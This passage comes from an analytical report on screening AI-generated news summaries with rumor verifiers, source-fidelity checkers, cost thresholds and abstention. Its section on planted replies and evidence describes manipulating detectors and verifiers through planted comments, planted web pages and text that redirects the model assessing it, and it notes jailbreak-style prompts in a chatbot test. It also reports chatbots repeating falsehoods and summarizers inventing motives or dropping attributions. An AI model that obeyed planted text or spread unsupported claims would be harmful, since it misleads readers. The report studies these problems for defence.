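| ERD | 0.528 | 0.316 | 40% |
| HEARD | 0.530 | 0.341 | 36% |
| CED | 0.524 | 0.394 | 25% |
| Agent with Llama 3 | 0.544 | 0.442 | 19% |
| Agent with GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.521 | 11% |
| Agent with Mistral | 0.511 | 0.497 | 3% |

The paper gives ERD's loss as 67.8%, apparently because it divides by the lower score. As a share of ERD's starting score, the loss is 40%.

Mistral's small loss is not much of an achievement either, because its score was already close to chance before the transfer. Also, the team trained only the agent. Mistral itself was identical in both versions, and it scored 0.493 when given just the first post of each thread.

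GPT-4o mini scored lower with the agent trained on PHEME (0.521) than from the first post alone (0.578). The agent stopped after an average of 1.8% of each thread. It had learned when to stop from threads about shootings and a plane crash, and that timing did not suit threads about a pandemic. A language model can therefore avoid the topic shortcuts of a small training set, but any trained component used with it can reintroduce them.

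### Does the model already know how the story ended?

A language model might do well on old rumors because its training data covered them. Claims that appeared after training would give the best evidence of its accuracy, but the results so far conflict.

*RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on newer ones. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tested the same model on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, which the paper places after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o was 74.5% accurate with a plain prompt and 83.9% accurate when language models debated each item first. Labeling every item "real" would have been 57% accurate.

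The second result shows that GPT-4o could do more than recall verdicts, but not how much better it would have done on older items from the same site. The first result doesn't prove that memory made the whole difference, because the newer claims may also have been harder. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* found signs of contamination even among recent claims in all six models it tested, because some new claims rest on older facts.

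Even telling which events are new to a model is difficult. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found that their actual knowledge cutoffs could differ from the developers' stated dates by months or years. A model can also have several partial cutoffs, because developers add information at different stages of training. A test of unseen news would therefore be safer with events from well after the stated date.

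A model that has seen a benchmark doesn't necessarily score well on it. *DCR* (2025) estimates that Qwen2.5-7B had substantial exposure to material related to LIAR2, a collection of fact-checked statements with six labels, yet the model did only slightly better than chance. Similarly, *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o was just 45% accurate on a merged version of Twitter15 and Twitter16.

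That low score doesn't rule out memory of the events, however. A model may have learned in training that Paul Walker died, but it can't infer from this whether the dataset labels a post about his death a true rumor or a non-rumor. Hindsight can even reduce accuracy, as it did with the Charlie Hebdo death toll.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones probably judge new claims much better, especially when they can search. A newsroom would still need a test that is updated as the news changes. *LiveFact* (2026) goes some way toward this by updating its claims over time and supplying evidence in time slices, so that a model can't use the full evidence on a story that is still developing.

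### Signals that have changed since 2015

Even if a model did learn general signs of a false rumor from PHEME, some of those signs no longer mean what they did when the researchers collected the posts.

Verification badges are the simplest example. One of the classifiers that Mu, Song and colleagues tested uses an account's follower count, number of past posts and verification status. In 2015, a badge meant that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a notable person or organization. Since 2023, most users have been able to get one by subscribing. A model that learned from the old data that badges signal reliability could treat a prankster on the quay who pays for one like an established reporter.

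An account's history may be a better guide. Wu and Hooi built a model that combines a post with other posts by the same publisher, and it improved accuracy on unseen events by an average of 14% over the best competing model. In the Twitter15 dataset, most publishers had posts with only one label. Some of this consistency may be artificial, because posts from verified media accounts were added to fill out the labels. A gate could use the history of the account behind a claim in a summary, but only if it had access to that account's earlier posts.

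Such data has become harder to get. Twitter ended its free program for academic researchers in 2023, after Kochkina's team had used the company's data service to collect the COVID-RV conversations. Old collections are also shrinking. When Liu, Yang and colleagues downloaded Twitter15 and Twitter16 again, so many tweets had disappeared that they merged the two. Scores from different years may therefore be based on different posts, even when the collection has the same name. More immediately, a gate that depends on live threads would stop working if the platform cut off access or raised its price.

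AI-written posts are another change. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how people can misuse language models to write comments, imitate different personalities and make a story look popular. The posts in PHEME predate these tools, so a model trained on them has no examples of one person using AI to write posts that seem to come from many people.

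### Planted replies and planted evidence

Replies can mislead a model even when nobody intends them to. In the tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.422 on PHEME when it read only the opening posts and 0.206 when it also read the replies.

Someone who wants a particular verdict can make this worse. The survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues cites several studies in which adversarial comments misled detectors, and others in which fake engagement did. A system that counts stances is vulnerable because planted replies change the count. In the ferry thread, three of the five replies deny the arrest and one supports it. Five planted replies in support would change the shares to 30% denial and 60% support without anyone having learned anything new about the captain.

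Manipulation can also suppress accurate news. If police had arrested the captain, the ferry company's friends could fill the thread with denials. A gate that blocked a sentence whenever denials were common would then block the accurate report of the arrest.

Systems that read documents can also be manipulated, since people can plant web pages as well as replies. The fake news site behind the Trump rabies story manipulated DuckDuckGo's summarizer this way. Wei, Hu and colleagues also describe attacks on the verifier itself, in which text the model is only supposed to assess also influences how it carries out the task. They conclude that a better language model alone won't solve this.

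Some researchers defend detectors by training them on reworded versions of the same false story, so that they rely less on style. Others have examined whether graph models can be mathematically guaranteed to resist certain kinds of tampering with their training data. For language models that act as judges, the survey recommends keeping instructions separate from untrusted text, testing with hostile inputs and making the model's stated confidence match its accuracy. For systems that search, it recommends tracking where each piece of evidence came from. It also notes that language models as the target of attacks have received comparatively little research so far. A newsroom should ask for test results against attackers who know about the defense and are trying to get around it, since a defense against past attacks may not work against new ones.

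In the meantime, a gate can limit the damage by using replies only as leads to check. Planted replies confirming the arrest would then not get it published, because the gate would still require a police statement or an independent report. Planted denials could still delay an accurate sentence while an editor checked it, which might be enough for someone who only wanted to keep the arrest out of the evening news.

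## Auditing a summary step by step

A publication gate that uses replies as leads and documents as evidence needs six steps:

1. Split the summary into single claims.
2. Link each claim to the source passage it came from.
3. Check that the passage supports the claim.
4. Look for threads and outside documents about the claim.
5. Reach a verdict of true, false or unverified.
6. Publish the claim, reword it, hold it or escalate it to an editor.

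Researchers have tested most of these steps separately. But a step that works well alone can fail when its input comes from the step before it, so the steps also need testing together.

An invented example shows where the trouble starts. A man with a knife attacks people at a city's central station at 5:30 p.m. At 7:45, a news summarizer writes:

> Three people have died in a knife attack at the central station. Police have named the attacker as Paul Renn. A second attacker escaped. The city hospital says it is treating 12 people. Renn attacked the station because he had lost his job there.

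The summarizer had the first four of these sources. The police statement came out just too late for it.

| Source | Time | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| News agency report | 6:10 p.m. | Three people have died. The attacker once worked at the station. |
| Local news site | 6:50 p.m. | A second attacker escaped. Social media posts name the attacker as Paul Renn, but police have not named anyone. |
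| Hospital statement | 7:05 p.m. | The hospital is treating 12 people. |
| Newspaper business page | The week before | The station's operator has cut 40 jobs. |
| Police statement | 7:40 p.m. | Four people have died. Officers have arrested one man. |

Only the sentence about the hospital is ready to publish.

### Splitting the summary into claims

Each of the first four sentences makes one main claim. The fifth makes two, that Renn lost his job at the station and that this was his motive, so the gate has to separate them.

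Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so the gate replaces "there" with "at the central station". But if it replaces every "he" with "Paul Renn", it copies an unconfirmed name into claims that didn't contain it. "The attacker" would be safer. The summary itself uses the name in its second and fifth sentences, so a gate that deleted only the second would leave the accusation in the fifth.

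In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of splitting to 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles. The summaries came from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet. A language model rewrote each summary as standalone sentences and compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted.

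These are summaries of single articles, so they are closer to what a gate would check than chatbot answers are. Every sentence was fully supported in only 42.1% of Comet's summaries, 25.3% of Edge's and 12.1% of Chrome's. The gate should therefore act on sentences, because holding every summary with a sentence that lacked full support would mean holding between 58% and 88% of them, depending on the browser. Most of the faults were minor. The researchers examined 90 summaries more closely and found mainly imprecise rewording and added background, with very little outright invention.

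The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a summary into claims makes the next check more accurate. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 break claims into smaller facts before ten checkers assessed them, and no checker's average score changed by more than half a point. But in *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker that gained a lot on long news articles. It got 15 claims right that one of its component models got wrong, eight of them by reading a summary one sentence at a time and isolating a single wrong detail. Both results make sense if splitting helps mainly with summaries of several sentences, which were only part of what Si and colleagues tested. The gate needs the split anyway so that it can remove one claim and keep the rest.

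### Linking claims to sources, and claims that nobody made

The hospital sentence is easy to link because one statement contains the whole claim. For Renn's motive, the gate finds two passages. The agency reported that the attacker once worked at the station, and the business page reported that the operator had cut 40 jobs. Both are accurate, but neither gives a motive or indicates that the attacker lost one of those jobs. The summarizer joined them with "because" and produced a claim that nobody had posted or published.

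The BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a real answer in which Copilot implied that public reactions to Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute had led to his resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump. Copilot offered no evidence for the connection, and the German broadcaster that assessed the answer found none in the public record.

Such a claim, like "Netanyahu arrested", has never circulated, so a rumor verifier can't help. The gate has to catch it by detecting that no passage states the connection.

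The gate has to allow some combinations, because combining sources is much of what a summarizer is for. If one report counts the people who died at the station and another counts those who died later in the hospital, adding the two figures is reasonable if nobody appears in both. A workable rule would require a claim that one thing caused another, or that two descriptions refer to the same person, to be stated in a passage. It could allow a total drawn from two passages if the gate can confirm that the counts don't overlap.

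### How well source-fidelity checkers work

A source-fidelity checker receives a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. This step needs no rumor research and no social media data. Si and colleagues count a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document.

The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported. Its main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026 the two best systems were practically tied, with GauntletScore at 79.51% on the 29,320 test claims and nimble-v4-max, a Bespoke Labs model, at 79.45%.

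GauntletScore asks two language models questions about each claim and brings in a third unless both are confident that the document supports the claim. It counts a contradiction only when two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they released its answer to every test claim, so others can check the score.

The results on news matter more to a publisher than the average. The table compares GauntletScore with one of its component models on two kinds of news summary.

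| Summaries | Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sentences | GauntletScore | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| Several sentences | Component model alone | 97.4% | 36.8% |
| One sentence, heavily reworded | GauntletScore | 64.9% | 85.0% |
| One sentence, heavily reworded | Component model alone | 76.5% | 75.1% |

On the longer summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 25 of 501 supported ones, so more than two in five of the claims it rejected were actually supported. This was still the best result on the leaderboard for that collection. GauntletScore caught errors that the component model missed, including swapped sides, wrong times and quantities, and a writer whom the article never named.

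On the one-sentence summaries, by contrast, GauntletScore caught most errors but rejected more than a third of the supported claims. A newsroom that changed the style of its summaries could therefore get very different results from the same checker. Both collections date from 2023 or earlier, and current summarizers may make different mistakes.

Scores from 2025 look better. FaithLens, a small model that Si and colleagues trained to explain its decisions, averaged 86.4, and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1. But the 2025 test used macro-F1, added a twelfth collection, and cleaned the data, because about one example in six in the original was ambiguous or mislabeled. The higher scores therefore don't mean that checkers got worse in 2026. For a gate, the more useful difference is price. Checking about 1,200 claims cost 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, so even a small newsroom could afford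 to check every sentence.

Errors add up over a summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several language models' judgments of 492 summary sentences with a person's labels. The most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the person on 10.0% to 14.3% of sentences, depending on the collection. The least accurate, a small Llama model, disagreed on up to 28.6%. If a checker is wrong about 10% to 14% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all five sentences of the station summary correctly only 46–59% of the time.

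An ideal checker would reject two of the five sentences, the one about the police naming Renn and the one about Renn's motive. It would accept the hospital's figure, and also the old death toll and the second attacker, because the sources contain them. A checker with GauntletScore's catch rate on the longer summaries would catch both unsupported sentences about a third of the time and miss both about one time in six.

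### When "reportedly" disappears

The local news site wrote that posts named Renn and that police had named nobody. The summarizer turned this into "Police have named the attacker as Paul Renn." While the police have still named nobody, the possible wordings differ in when they are true:

| Wording | If Renn was the attacker | If he was not |
|---|---|---|
| "Posts name the attacker as Paul Renn." | True | True |
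| "The attacker was Paul Renn." | True | False |
| "Police have named the attacker as Paul Renn." | False | False |

The first sentence accurately reports a rumor. The second drops "posts name", so its truth depends on whether the rumor is true. The third adds the police, which makes it false whether or not the rumor is true. A rumor verifier is likely to assess the second sentence, because people argue about that claim in the replies. If the verifier correctly labeled it "true", a poorly designed gate would then publish the third.

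A post on X made a similar error after a gunman killed four people at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon, in October 2026. It announced that police had confirmed the attacker's name, when police had said only that the suspect was a 16-year-old from Bend. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that The Washington Post named somebody else the next day and that a county spokesperson then confirmed the suspect's identity. The fact check gives the suspect's first and last names in two different orders, so a gate that required an exact match could have rejected the right name.

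AI systems can omit an attribution without adding a false one. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes how Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. In another answer, Copilot relied on an interview with a politician to state as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Copilot was answering questions in both cases, but a summarizer could make the same mistake with a single article.

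A checker that outputs only "supported" or "unsupported" may struggle with attributed or hedged claims. If an article reads "witnesses described a second attacker", people could reasonably disagree about whether it supports the claim that there was one. Checkers' average scores don't show how often they detect a lost hedge. The gate should therefore identify who made each claim and, separately, how certain they were, then compare both with the summary. It also needs the whole article, because the caveat may come near the end.

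### Finding a thread for a sentence without replies

The claim about the second attacker passes the fidelity check because the local site stated it as fact. The gate therefore has to check the claim against evidence from outside the summarizer's sources, and rumor research is relevant to this step.

Rumor verifiers take a post and its replies as input, and a new summary has no replies. The gate could give the verifier only the sentence from the summary, but the verifier would then have to judge the claim by wording that the summarizer produced. The alternative is to trace the claim back to posts that people have discussed.

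In PHEME, journalists did this matching by hand. Zubiaga and colleagues show two posts from one story about Russia, the first about whether Putin is facing a palace coup and the second about whether his absence could indicate one. A gate would have to recognize such matches automatically. It should match "A second attacker escaped" with "there were two of them, one ran toward the river", but not with "police have arrested a second man", which is a different claim about a similar subject.

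Some claims will have no thread to find. People rarely dispute a hospital's patient numbers, and nobody had made the claim about Renn's motive before the summarizer wrote it. A rule requiring a supportive thread before publication would block the only sentence that is ready to publish.

Suppose the gate finds a thread about the man who ran toward the river. It has 40 replies, and most of the people replying believe the post, but one writes, "That was a station guard chasing him." A verifier influenced by the majority might label the rumor true. The survey by Zubiaga and colleagues cites a study of three false rumors about the Boston Marathon bombing, in which supporting tweets outnumbered corrections by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1.

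Newer verifiers still carry this risk. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (Bilal, Nakov and colleagues, 2024) presents one that combines the reply tree with stance, and its macro-F1 on unseen PHEME events was 0.434. The sensible verdict on the second attacker is "unverified". The most useful result of the search is the reply about the guard, which an editor can ask the police about.

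The thread search could make an outdated death toll look correct. Posts from half past six would support a death toll of three, because that was the figure at the time. Only a search for newer documents finds the police statement.

### What happens to each claim

| Claim | Source fidelity | Threads | Newer documents | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people died | Passes | Old posts agree | Police now say four | Reword |
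| Police named Renn | Fails | Many posts repeat the name | Police have named nobody | Remove |
| A second attacker escaped | Passes | Unverified, with one useful reply | No confirmation | Escalate |
| The hospital is treating 12 people | Passes | None | No change | Publish |
| Renn attacked because he lost his job | Fails | None | No motive given | Remove |

The gate could publish two sentences immediately: "Police say that four people have died in a knife attack at the central station. The city hospital says it is treating 12 people." An editor should decide whether to mention a second attacker. People near the station need to know if somebody dangerous is at large, but a false alarm could cause panic. If no editor is available, the gate could publish "Unconfirmed reports mention a second attacker", which is accurate and accuses nobody by name.

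The same wording would be a poor choice for Renn because it would spread an accusation against a man who may have had nothing to do with the attack.

The rumor component contributed to only one of the five decisions. In that case, the document search would have raised a doubt without it by finding no police confirmation. The thread added a possible explanation that no document contained.

A gate can also block the correct sentence. If the hospital had written "a dozen people", a program that compared digits might not find the number 12. GauntletScore has a rule that compares numbers in the claim with those in the source. Across the whole benchmark, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims were much more common in the benchmark, as they are in most news summaries.

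### Testing the joins

To measure how much accuracy is lost between two steps, developers can run the second step on perfect input and then on the first step's real output. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replacing the annotators' evidence with the results of a simple search lowered Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by 49 points on the AVeriTeC claims, but by 11 points, from 70.9% to 60.0%, on 55 claims about climate change. Because the loss can vary this much between subjects, a newsroom would need to measure it on its own kind of news.

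The same method would work for the rest of the gate. Developers could compare claims separated by a person with claims separated by the program, or threads that journalists matched to a sentence with threads that the program found. The second comparison is the most important for rumor verification, and nobody appears to have published it for news summaries.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) reports the closest test of a whole gate. The system uses no social media threads. One language model lists up to ten claims in a summary. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the original article, the introductions of three Wikipedia pages and five snippets from a web search. Two other models rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is above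 0.5, the first model rewrites the faulty words and the process repeats, up to three times.

Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error. It left all 43 accurate summaries unchanged, which is valuable in a tool for screening summaries. But it barely improved the faulty ones, whose average factuality score, assigned by a language model, rose from 67 to 69 out of 100. When the researchers used a Llama model to direct the process, it made no corrections.

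Three human raters saw a larger improvement on a sample of 50 summaries, rating factual reliability at 4.08 out of 5, up from 3.72. An improvement of that size is hard to reconcile with a system that changed only a small fraction of the summaries.

The scoring rule may explain some of the missed errors. If one model rates a claim as certainly contradicted by the evidence and the other rates it as not contradicted at all, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim passes. A claim with no evidence also gets 0.5 and passes. That made little difference in this test, where the article was always available, but it would be a serious flaw in a system meant to block unconfirmed claims. The 2,000-character limit is another weakness, since the system can't detect a caveat later in the article. Checking took about 60 seconds per summary, which is acceptable for a news alert but far too slow for a search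 engine.

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) tested language models on 92 machine-written news stories with false claims, such as one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. Even with retrieval, the models could not assess a significant proportion of the claims. The paper concludes that a checker needs a separate way to handle claims about new events, which existing sources can't confirm or refute. Because the stories were invented, the result is weak evidence about summaries of real articles, but a gate would also lack sources to check claims against in the first hour after an attack.

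### No direct test on news summaries

There appears to be no published test of a rumor verifier on machine-written news summaries. Any estimate of how well one would screen summaries before publication, favorable or not, is therefore an inference from other tasks, mostly from threads that journalists had already selected.

Bilal and colleagues combine rumors and summaries in another way, by summarizing a thread to explain a verifier's verdict. Their system scores how much each post contributed to the verdict, keeps the posts that supported it and condenses them into a short text with the main story and the majority opinion. When the summaries used only the top quarter of those posts, GPT-3.5 judged that 30% suggested the verifier's own verdict, 47% a different one and 24% none. GPT-3.5 may have misread some summaries, but an editor who relied on one could still easily misunderstand the verifier's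 verdict.

Research on crisis reports is closer to news. CrisisFACTS was a competition at TREC, an annual series of search technology tests, in which systems wrote daily summaries of disasters from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and news sites. A generated item could draw on several posts, so the merging problem could arise there too. According to *CrisisFACTS 2023*, by Buntain, Horne and colleagues, assessors labeled each fact as useful, poor, redundant or lagged (already covered in an earlier day's summary). They had no "false" label, so a clear report of a second explosion that never happened could have counted as useful.

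*CrisisLTLSum* (2022), a collection of timelines and summaries of local emergencies, asked people to rate the summaries' accuracy. But the raters compared each summary with its timeline, so a summary that faithfully repeated a false post could get the top rating.

Like any fair test of a verifier, a direct test would need new events and frozen evidence. It would also need the AI summaries from the first few hours. Journalists would record whether each claim matched its source and whether anybody had confirmed it by then. They would record whether it was true once the facts were known. Running the gate on the saved material with and without its rumor component would show how many errors it catches with the threads that it misses with the documents alone, and how many accurate claims it holds back because of the threads.

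## Error rates, thresholds and human review

Until someone runs such a test, a newsroom can estimate a gate's effect from three numbers: the share of claims that are false before any check (the base rate), the share of false claims the verifier catches, and the share of true claims it wrongly flags.

### What a gate does to 1,000 claims

All the figures in this example are assumptions. A summarizer writes 1,000 claims, and 5% of them are false. The verifier catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly flags 15% of the true ones. The gate holds every claim the verifier flags.

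The gate stops 30 of the 50 false claims and publishes the other 20. It also holds about 143 of the 950 true claims, so only about one flag in six is right. In the first hours after a shooting, perhaps 30% of claims are false. The same verifier then gives very different results:

| | Ordinary day, 5% false | Chaotic event, 30% false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 30 | 180 |
| False claims published | 20 | 120 |
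| True claims held | 143 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 63% |
| False share of published claims | 2.4% | 17% |

The gate cuts the error rate roughly in half both on an ordinary day and during the chaotic event. But readers following the chaotic event still get a higher share of false claims than they would on an ordinary day with no gate. Flags are more reliable during the event because there are more false claims to find, even though the verifier is no better.

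A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 60/15, or 4. On an ordinary day, a flag raises those odds from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of 17%. A ratio of 4 is optimistic for rumor verification. The sequence model reached about 3.9 on unseen events, but it was detecting unverified claims, and systems for identifying false claims have mostly done worse.

Holding whole summaries would be much more disruptive than holding single claims. If the verifier wrongly flags 15% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 56% of summaries that contain five true claims (1 − 0.85⁵). The share would be lower if false alarms cluster in certain summaries. To flag fewer than one in ten of these summaries, a verifier with independent errors could wrongly flag no more than about 2% of true claims.

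The same problem occurs with real tools that check citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well verifiers detect invented or garbled references in scientific papers. It treats 2% as a realistic proportion of bad references at a conference. At that base rate, about 16% of the flags from the best independent verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct.

Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if 5% of the claims it checked were false, 24% of its flags would be right, compared with 17% in the example. Cutting false alarms raises that share more. In the example, 39% of flags would be right if the verifier wrongly flagged 5% of true claims instead of 15%, though it would catch no more errors.

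In the same test, most of the models wrongly flagged far more genuine references when the papers were newer than their training data. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, although two recent Claude models showed almost no change. This matters for news because breaking news is always newer than a model's training data. False alarms can also increase even if the newsroom changes nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September, when the researchers repeated the test through the same outside service.

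*The Future of Facts* (2026) counts a verifier as useful only if it is more accurate than always guessing the more likely answer. The verifier in the example fails this test on an ordinary day, because it is 84% accurate and approving everything would be 95% accurate. But the test treats publishing a falsehood and delaying a fact as equally bad, and few editors would agree.

### When to hold a claim

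A gate can take these costs into account. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, D the cost of delaying a true claim and F the cost of publishing a false one. If the gate publishes the claim, the expected cost is p × F. If it holds the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Holding is cheaper when

(1 − p) × D < p × F

Adding p × D to both sides gives D < p × (D + F), so the gate should

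hold the claim when p > D / (D + F)

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this rule. An editor only needs to decide how many times worse one mistake is than the other. If publishing a falsehood is nine times as bad as delaying a fact, the gate should hold any claim with more than a 10% chance of being false. For an accusation against the ferry captain, the ratio might be 99 to 1, which lowers the threshold to 1%. Delaying a warning that an attacker is still at large could lead to deaths, so the threshold for that claim should be higher. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

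The rule also shows when the verifier's flags should change what the gate does. Holding is the better choice when the ratio of F to D is above the value in the last column below.

| Claim | Chance that it is false | Hold if F/D is above |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ordinary day | 17% | 4.8 |
| Not flagged, ordinary day | 2.4% | 40 |
| Flagged, chaotic event | 63% | 0.6 |
| Not flagged, chaotic event | 17% | 5.0 |

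A newsroom that sets the ratio at 10 should hold the flagged claims on an ordinary day and publish the rest. In the chaotic event, it should hold every claim, including those the verifier approved, until it has better evidence. A newsroom that sets the ratio at 2 should ignore the flags on an ordinary day and publish every claim.

Holding a claim also takes an editor's time. If each review adds a loss of R, the threshold becomes (D + R) / (D + F), so longer reviews are a reason to hold fewer claims. Adding the word "unconfirmed" usually lowers F, so the gate can publish a reworded claim at a higher p.

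### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule works only if p is calibrated. For example, about 10% of the claims that the verifier gives a 10% chance of being false should be false. Suppose it gives each claim in a group a 2% chance of being false, but 20% of them are false. With a threshold of 10%, the gate would publish all of them when it should have held them all.

Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by the system's confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

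calibration error = Σ (group's share of verdicts) × |accuracy − confidence|

In the citation test, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger treat an error below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.041, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the fewest false alarms of the language models, scored 0.297. A newsroom therefore can't assume that a verifier with few false alarms also gives reliable probabilities.

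Rumor verifiers can be much worse calibrated. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models*, a 2020 study, tested a version of branchLSTM that predicts whether a rumor is true, false or unverified. On PHEME, the network's own confidence scores had a calibration error of 0.646, meaning that confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 65 percentage points on average. The researchers reduced the error to 0.173 with histogram binning, which groups scores on a separate set of threads and replaces each score with its group's actual accuracy. With another measure of uncertainty, they reduced it to 0.088.

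Good calibration alone doesn't make a verifier useful. On a day when 5% of claims are false, a program that gave every claim a 5% chance of being false would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish the false claims from the true ones.

Calibration can also fail when the news changes. Evidence that justifies a probability of 10% at a base rate of 5% justifies about 48% at a base rate of 30%. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how to adjust for such a change, but the adjustment requires the new base rate, which nobody knows in the first hour after an attack.

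### What abstention gains

A system can also abstain, or give no verdict, when it is too uncertain. Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates, sets the best threshold for abstaining. If abstaining is c times as bad as a wrong verdict, the system should abstain whenever the probability of its most likely label is 1 − c or lower. For example, if asking an editor is a tenth as bad as a wrong verdict, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

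The 2020 study also measured how much abstention improves rumor verification. The researchers estimated model uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its answers varied. They estimated data uncertainty by training the network to predict how hard each thread was to judge. They then discarded the most uncertain half of the verdicts. The table gives accuracy with the better of the two methods.

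| Test | All verdicts | Most certain half |
|---|---|---|
| PHEME, all events pooled | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| PHEME, half of each event | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| Twitter15 | 59.1% | 82.1% |
| Twitter16 | 78.8% | 95.7% |

The impressive results on Twitter15 and Twitter16 came from tests that did not hold out whole events. On PHEME, most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers discarded half of the verdicts within each event instead of pooling the events, leaving a gain of about three points. Pooling probably let the system drop most of the threads from the hardest events. A gate used during a breaking story can't do that, so the three-point gain is the better guide to its performance.

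Abstention can also lower accuracy. When the researchers discarded the half of each event's verdicts with the highest model uncertainty, accuracy fell for four of the nine events. In the Ferguson threads, it fell from 6.2% to 1.4% because most of the few correct verdicts were in the discarded half.

Accuracy can also rise while performance on rarer labels falls. In another experiment on PHEME, a second classifier chose which verdicts to discard. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 39.9%, but macro-F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.196.

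Stronger models leave less room for improvement. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain". The agent gave a verdict on 89 of 95 claims and got 87 right. The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 and got 93 right. Both systems gave two wrong verdicts, so abstention left six claims for a person to check without reducing the number of errors. The claims covered subjects such as geography and common misconceptions, for which evidence is much easier to find than for breaking news.

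Developers can also choose the abstention threshold to meet a target error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that tries different thresholds on examples with known answers. For each threshold, it calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among the answers the system would give, then picks the most permissive threshold whose estimate stays within the target. A newsroom could set the target at no more than 2% errors among published claims. The guarantee would no longer hold if a new event produced claims unlike those in the examples.

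### Chatbots that stopped refusing

Chatbots used to abstain from news questions much more often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested ten leading chatbots with prompts about false claims in August 2024 and again in August 2025. Refusals fell from 31% to 0%, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which led chatbots to answer more prompts but also to draw on unreliable pages, some of which propagandists had created for chatbots to find.

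| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the falsehood | 18% | 35% |
| Refused to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the falsehood | 51% | 65% |
| False share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots also debunked more falsehoods. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) counts refusals and repeated falsehoods equally, as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how much worse repeating a falsehood is than refusing to answer. If it is twice as bad, the weighted total of failures rose slightly, from 67 to 70 per 100 prompts.

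Every claim in NewsGuard's test was false, so the test can't measure how much accurate news is lost when chatbots refuse to answer. It was also small. Euronews (2025) reports that the August 2025 round used ten claims, with three prompts for each. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Most readers would never write the third kind. NewsGuard supplies data for AI safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

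Products vary widely around the average. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), Inflection's chatbot repeated falsehoods in 57% of its answers in 2025. Gemini did so in 17%, up from 7% a year earlier, and Claude's rate did not change.

Results from other months differ too. In June 2025, NewsGuard found that 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods 28.5% of the time and refused to answer 11.5% of the time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a falsehood rate of just over 28% for January 2026. In the 2026 test with NPR, chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than search results did. The rise from 18% to 35% therefore reflects only two months and is not evidence of a steady trend. It still suggests that a summarizer with web search and no option to abstain can pass on falsehoods that a more cautious one would leave out.

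### When the verifier shares the summarizer's mistakes

The first example assumed that the verifier catches 60% of the summarizer's false claims. The actual rate may be lower if both use similar models or read the same search results.

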